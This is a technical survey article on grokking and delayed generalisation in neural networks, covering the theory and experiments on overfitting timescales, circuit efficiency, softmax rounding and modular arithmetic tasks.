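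The output weights control when the network overfits because they limit how much noise it can fit. By a theorem that Peter Bartlett proved in 1996, the network's ability to fit random labels is at most proportional to a√(p/n), which equals a/√(αm). Fitting noise of size τ therefore requires output weights of order τ√m. If they start at order 1, they need a time proportional to m to grow that large, so larger networks overfit later. This comparison keeps n/(mp) fixed, so doubling the neurons also doubles the training points. It does not show that adding neurons alone postpones overfitting.

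The final test error is about that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data. In one of Montanari and Urbani's examples, τ is 0.3 and the target's average square is 1.07, of which 0.9 comes from its linear part. Their formulas give a test error of 0.045 after the first period and between 0.13 and 0.15 at the end, compared with 0.58 for always predicting zero. By the end, the network has lost the nonlinear part of the target but kept the linear part, which survives because the product of a (order √m) and v (order 1/√m) stays of order 1. An XOR-like target has no linear part, so a kernel method would be near chance on it with this amount of data. Montanari and Urbani's analysis does not cover that case because it assumes a target with a linear part.

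If the output weights start at order √m instead, the network does not learn features. It quickly reaches the error of the best linear rule, and afterwards its hidden weights move only at right angles to u, so no stopping time gives a good network. With small starting weights, any stopping time between the end of the first period and order m is nearly as good as the best one, so the stopping time need not be chosen precisely when m is large.

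Simulations of actual networks trained by stochastic gradient descent agree well with the calculated curves. Montanari and Urbani also prove, without the Gaussian approximation, that for bounded activations the gap between test and training error at time t is at most a constant times (a₀ + a₁t)²/√m, where a₁ is another constant. This rules out overfitting before a time of order m^(¼). For 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants, the proof rules out overfitting only up to a time of about 10, while the calculation predicts that it starts near time 10,000.

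### Losing features without overfitting

A network can also lose features when it has no fixed training set to memorise. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, study nearly the same network and target but draw a fresh batch of examples at every step. For a very wide network, they obtain essentially the same two equations as in Montanari and Urbani's first period. The output weight a changes slowly, and the alignment v adjusts quickly to its current value. For small v, v settles to a value proportional to 1/a, so the neurons gradually turn away from u if a keeps growing.

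Whether a keeps growing depends on how well the activation suits the target. Imai and colleagues prove that the alignment decays to zero if the network's output weights start large enough and the nonlinear parts of the activation and the target do not match, for example because their quadratic terms have opposite signs. In one example, the activation has linear, quadratic and cubic coefficients of 1, 1 and 1, and the target has 1, −2 and 1. The condition then holds for any starting output weight above about 0.38, and the alignment shrinks like t^(−⅓). In simulations with 500 and 1,000 neurons in 10,000 dimensions, the alignment also declined gradually while the output weights grew.

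As in the regression problem with a fixed training set, the network keeps the linear part of the target. But in the calculated examples the test loss keeps falling instead of rising. It approaches the value that a lazy network would reach, which is higher than the value the network reaches when it keeps its features. Early stopping would not lower the loss in such a run, and the loss curve would not show that the neurons were losing the hidden direction. For some targets, starting with smaller output weights can prevent the network from losing its features, but that choice has to be made before training begins.

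## Is this the same thing as grokking?

Delayed generalisation became a research subject of its own after Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to complete arithmetic tables. The networks were two-layer transformers, the type behind today's language models, with about 400,000 weights. One table contained equations of the form x ÷ y = z modulo 97, where z is the number from 0 to 96 for which z × y leaves remainder x when divided by 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

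In the best-known grokking run, the network trained on half of the 9,312 equations. Training accuracy was almost perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the other half stayed near 1%, the chance level for 97 possible answers, until about step 100,000, and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the unseen equations rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, so the network was giving its wrong answers more and more probability.

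The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table for combining permutations of five objects, each percentage point less data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, so five points less would make it five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose nearly together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table.

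Besides the move from lazy training to feature learning, researchers have attributed the delay to oversized weights, competition between two solutions inside the network, and how the loss behaves once outputs become large.

### Weights that are too large

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) trained networks while holding the total size of the weights fixed, and repeated this for many sizes. Above a certain size, the training loss was always close to zero. The test loss was lowest near one size and higher on both sides of it. So a network that starts with large weights can fit its data without its weights moving far, and its test loss falls only after weight decay has shrunk the weights into the range where test loss is low. The time this takes is proportional to 1/λ, as in ridge regression.

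They checked this with a network that learned to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples. When the starting weights were twice the usual size, the network did not generalise without weight decay, generalised late with weak weight decay, and generalised sooner with strong weight decay. When they were half the usual size, it generalised quickly at every weight decay setting. Large starting weights also delayed generalisation on ordinary data. With 1,000 film reviews and weights six times the usual size, a network fitted the reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000. The same networks showed no delay with standard starting weights.

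Arithmetic tasks show a delay even with standard weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network needs larger weights to memorise a table than to use its rule. For addition modulo N (with N = 97, for example), the output layers must learn roughly N² separate sums if the numbers have arbitrary representations, but only about N if the representation is well ordered. The weights therefore grow during memorisation and shrink afterwards. When Liu and colleagues kept the weights small throughout, the delay nearly disappeared.

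Kumar and colleagues found that networks can also generalise late while their weights grow, which is the main difficulty for this account. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They trained a two-layer network on modular addition. Without intervention, it generalised when its total weight size reached a value that varied by only 1% to 2% between training sets of different sizes, which looks like a threshold. But when they held the weights at a chosen multiple of that value, the network still generalised, and each 10% increase in weight size roughly doubled the time it took. Rescaling the weights once, halfway through training, had little effect because they soon returned to their usual size.

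The size of the weights therefore affects how quickly these networks generalise, but generalisation doesn't require one particular size. The result weakened when the network included layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, because the size of the weights then no longer determines the size of the outputs. The XOR network also fits the account poorly. Its weights start near zero and only grow, so Liu and colleagues would expect it to generalise quickly, but it memorises the training data before it generalises.

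### Two solutions in one network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network computes after it has generalised. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add modulo 113, using about 3,800 of the 12,769 pairs. The trained network turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113 for a few whole numbers k, adds the angles of the two inputs, and gives each possible answer c a score built from

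cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

This cosine is 1 for the right answer, whatever k is. For a wrong answer, the cosines for different k partly cancel. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5, and an answer that is off by one would score about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these values of k from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they kept only these five, the loss fell by 70%.

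Researchers call this kind of internal mechanism a circuit. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that a network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and that the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces larger scores from weights of the same total size. Larger scores lower the cross-entropy loss and larger weights raise the weight-decay penalty, so training gradually strengthens the efficient circuit and weakens the other. Test accuracy rises late if the efficient circuit also forms slowly.

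On this account, a memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, while a rule needs the same weight however many examples it covers. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should therefore need less weight than the rule. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the whole addition table and continued to train them on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The size at which this happened was the same for every strength of weight decay, as predicted. They also trained 200 networks on sets slightly above the estimated critical size. At least six ended with a late rise to middling accuracy, 83% in one case.

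This account carries unusual weight because it predicted new behaviour before anyone had seen it, which few theories of grokking have done. Its weakness is that it depends on weight decay, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that some networks grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient solutions, though less strongly, but they did not test this. The proof for the XOR network does not involve efficiency.

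### When rounding stops the learning

Networks that choose among many classes usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The common 32-bit number format has limited precision, so 1 + 0.00000005 rounds to exactly 1. Once the right answer's score exceeds the others by about 17, the computed loss on that example is zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the right answer's score.

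In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues argue that this failure is why many networks never generalise without weight decay. They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. When trained on 40% of the addition table, the network memorised the training data, but its test accuracy stayed at chance. With more data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when many examples reached the rounding limit. With 64-bit numbers, it stopped later. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly, the network generalised without weight decay while its weights grew substantially.

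Rounding explains why learning stops, but Prieto and colleagues explain the delay separately. After a network has fitted its training data, it can lower the loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which changes no prediction. In their networks, updates to the output layer pointed largely in this direction. They built an optimiser that discards the part of each update that only lengthens the weight vector. A transformer trained with it reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a memorising phase first.

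Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, later rewrote the softmax calculation so that the small gradient is not lost to rounding, without changing the function itself. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the networks still memorised first and generalised later, but they generalised sooner than with the standard calculation and averaged 100% final test accuracy instead of 94%. Rounding errors can therefore slow the late rise in test accuracy or lower its final value, but they do not cause the delay.

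Neither effect can operate in the XOR experiment. The network's outputs after the first step are around 10⁻¹¹, far from the rounding limit, and scaling up outputs this small reduces the loss of 0.69 by only a tiny fraction.

### Two-layer networks that learn to add

Theorems on arithmetic tasks also exist for networks with one hidden layer, which makes a closer comparison possible. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) study such a network with the activation z². In one version of the task, the input is one of N³ triples (a, b, c), and the target depends on whether a + b equals c modulo N.

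A lazy network provably cannot learn addition from a small share of the triples. Because the numbers are arbitrary symbols, training treats them all alike. Shuffling their names would not change the network's average performance, so learning addition is as hard as learning every shuffled version of it. A lazy network behaves as a kernel method, which can only combine n functions, one for each training point, and these cannot approximate so many different targets. Unless n is at least a fixed fraction of the N³ triples, the expected test loss is at least half that of always answering zero. The kernel can still fit the training data perfectly if the network is wide enough.

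Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that any network that fits the data with its largest weight close to the minimum possible generalises from slightly more than N² triples. For the more usual task of naming the sum of a pair, about N^(5/3) of the N² pairs are enough, up to logarithms. Leaving out constants, that is about 2,600 of the 12,769 pairs for N = 113. In their experiments, the kernel hardly changed before the network had fitted its training data and changed a great deal afterwards. Smaller starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy, although both then rose more slowly. Mohamadi and colleagues show that solutions that generalise exist, and training reached them in their simulations, but they do not prove that training moves from the first phase to such a solution.

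Tian (2026) tries to describe grokking in three stages using the *Li2* framework, first set out in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. In the first, lazy stage, the output weights fit the training data using random hidden features. In the second, the gradient reaching the hidden layer carries information about the labels, and each neuron independently climbs an energy function whose peaks are the useful features. In the third, the neurons interact, and the gradient shifts towards features the network has not yet learned.

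The theory of the last stage includes a repulsion theorem, which states that two neurons with similar responses push each other apart. Yongzhong Xu tested the theorem's sign rule in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), using a network of 2,048 neurons that learned addition modulo 71. Among the 200 most similar pairs of neurons, the rule held for 86.5% after 50 passes through the data and for 98.5% after 300. With ReLU neurons, the figure reached 100%.

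This is weaker support than it seems, because the rule follows from the algebra of matrix inverses. It relates an entry of an inverse matrix to the similarity of two neurons' responses, and it holds for any responses, trained or random. The early disagreements must therefore come from the numerical calculation. The timing also counts against repulsion as the trigger, because agreement rose above 95% about 35 passes after test accuracy had reached 99%.

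The controls in the same study are more informative. All networks fitted the training data by pass 25. With weight decay of 0.0002, test accuracy passed 50% at around pass 102, but without weight decay it stayed below that level for all 400 passes. With weight decay of 0.00001, none of five networks generalised within 600 passes, which would have looked like permanent memorisation, but one that trained for longer generalised at pass 1,527.

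### Arithmetic and the XOR mixture side by side

Mohamadi and colleagues list the XOR experiment of Xu and colleagues among the demonstrations of grokking. The table compares it with the arithmetic runs.

| | XOR mixture | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy at first | 50%, chance for two classes | About 1%, chance for 97 or 113 classes |
| Training data | 200 noisy points in 40,000 dimensions | Often 30% to 50% of a finite table without noise |
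| Training accuracy and loss during the delay | 100%, with the loss still near 0.69 | 100%, with the loss near zero |
| Training data fitted by | Step 1 | Step 1,000 (Power and colleagues) |
| Test accuracy rises | Within a handful of steps, by calculation | From about step 100,000 |
| Weight decay | None | Common, but absent in some runs |
| Wrong labels | 5%, memorised throughout | None |
| Memorised part after generalising | Stays in the weights | Shrinks under weight decay |

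The closest similarity to grokking is that a symmetry prevents the early solution from generalising. The averaging classifier cannot give x and −x the same label, and a lazy network trained on arithmetic cannot favour the true addition table over its shuffled versions. In both cases, the hidden neurons have to change before the network can do better.

The delays are harder to equate. The XOR network generalises while its training loss has barely moved, without the long stretch of near-zero loss that made the arithmetic runs so surprising. The ratio of generalisation time to fitting time may be as small as 3 in the XOR experiment, compared with around 1,000 in the division run of Power and colleagues. But this ratio also varies greatly between arithmetic runs, and is only about 4 in the modulo-71 experiment. It is about 16 in the XOR run of *Let Me Grok for You*, which used weight decay and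 ordinary starting weights. An XOR mixture can therefore produce a delay of the arithmetic kind, and the single-step version is an extreme case in which tiny starting weights compress the whole process.

How suddenly test accuracy rises doesn't distinguish this delay from grokking either. In the division run, test accuracy took several hundred thousand steps to climb from chance to nearly 100%, far longer than the plateau before it. The climb looks abrupt because the plot has a logarithmic time axis. In the XOR experiment, everything happens in so few steps that it makes little sense to ask whether the rise is sudden.

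The clearest difference is whether the network keeps what it memorised. The XOR network keeps its memorised labels, including the flipped ones, because they hardly affect its predictions on new points. In Nanda and colleagues' account of arithmetic, memorisation does affect predictions on new inputs, and test loss falls steeply only as weight decay removes it. The number of input dimensions also matters in arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues usually gave their network 226 input values, one for each possible first and second number. When they replaced these with a random code of 14 binary digits per number, memorising became harder and training and test accuracy rose together.

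### Does grokking need weight decay?

Several experiments seem to show that grokking depends on regularisation, particularly weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers never generalised on modular addition without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and they took longer to generalise when weight decay was smaller. The modulo-71 networks behaved the same way within their 400 passes. On permutations, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes they tried.

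Delayed generalisation does not strictly require weight decay. The division experiment that made grokking famous used none, and Power and colleagues state in their appendix that they left it out to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), two-layer networks grok many modular functions under plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with no explicit regularisation. Kumar and colleagues found the same in their two-layer networks, and the XOR experiment also used no weight decay.

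Whether a network needs weight decay depends on how the training loss affects the weights after the network has fitted the data. In ridge regression, the leftover noise lies in directions that have no effect on the training loss, so only weight decay can remove it. In the XOR mixture, the gradient alone turns the neurons towards the centres. Arithmetic with the cross-entropy loss is an intermediate case, in which the gradient continues to improve the network after it has fitted the data, but ever more slowly, and rounding can stop the process before predictions on new inputs improve.

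The experiments with corrected calculations support this middle case. Barron and colleagues trained a network on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard softmax, test accuracy reached 61%, then fell to 23% around step 1,250, when the scores reached the rounding limit. With the corrected version, it reached 85%. Numerical failure therefore accounts for much of the apparent need for weight decay on this task, though the corrected networks reached 100% with weight decay.

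The squared-error loss avoids the rounding problem because it penalises scores that overshoot their targets. This helps explain why two-layer networks trained with that loss so often grok without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, so the squared-error loss isn't enough for deeper networks.

### Progress that test accuracy does not show

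A network can be changing while its test curve is flat. Nanda and colleagues tracked two measures based on the five values of k that their finished network used. The restricted loss is the loss when only those five contribute to the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five are removed. Removing them does little harm if the network has only memorised its data.

During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples and the restricted loss stayed high. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was therefore relying more on the general rule, even for examples it had already memorised. Test loss dropped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, after most of the learning had happened, as weight decay removed what was left of the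 memorised solution.

The XOR network has a similar hidden stage, during which its neurons align more strongly with the centres. The parity networks in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* also have one, even though they train on fresh data at every step. Hidden progress can therefore occur in networks that don't memorise, and finding it does not show that a run will grok in the sense of Power and colleagues.

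These measures are seriously limited as predictors of generalisation because they require the answer in advance. The five values of k come from the finished network, and measuring alignment in the XOR network requires the true centres. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the drop will occur. More general measures have not yet proved reliable. In Yongzhong Xu's slowest run, a measure based on Tian's lazy stage gave a signal 567 passes before test accuracy rose, but with ReLU neurons it gave the signal at pass zero, before any training.

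### Does it happen in ordinary training?

Much of the evidence comes from settings that researchers chose because they produce a delay. The delays on film reviews and handwritten digits, for example, disappear with standard settings, and the long delays in arithmetic occur mainly when the training set is close to the smallest that works.

Even on arithmetic, the model has to be a suitable size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the range of sizes at which networks consistently grok narrows as the modulus grows. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no size tested produced a delay in all ten runs. If that trend continues, networks would grok less reliably at larger moduli, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a general law of training.

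Two recent lines of work look for grokking in language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) follows models of 35 to 130 million weights early in training and tests them on five grammatical patterns. These models never train on the test task itself, so the paper divides the test examples by whether their phrases had appeared in the training text. The models did well first on examples with familiar phrases and only later on the others.

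Improving on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones resembles the gap between training and test accuracy, but only loosely. Familiar phrases are probably also more common and therefore easier, so a model that had memorised nothing might improve in the same order. Grokking is surprising because models fit their training data before they generalise, and the study does not show that these models did so.

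The other claim concerns much larger models. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Li and colleagues (2025) describe their work as "the first empirical evidence of grokking in large-scale LLM pretraining". They report that generalisation arrives at different times in different subject areas, often well after the training loss has levelled off. However, a flat training loss does not imply perfect accuracy on the training data. The loss is an average over a large and varied body of text, so it can stay nearly flat while the model improves on a small part of that text. The finding is therefore stronger evidence of late improvement in particular areas than of a transition from complete memorisation to generalisation.

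Barron and colleagues write that the extreme score differences that trigger the softmax failure are uncommon in standard large-scale training, although their correction adds little overhead. This suggests that at least one part of the arithmetic explanation rarely applies at scale. Varma and colleagues offer a broader reason to expect grokking to be rare there. A sharp late rise needs one group of circuits that memorise quickly, another that generalise slowly, and nothing in between. A language model needs many mechanisms, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably form at many different speeds. If so, individual abilities could still arrive late while the overall test loss falls smoothly.
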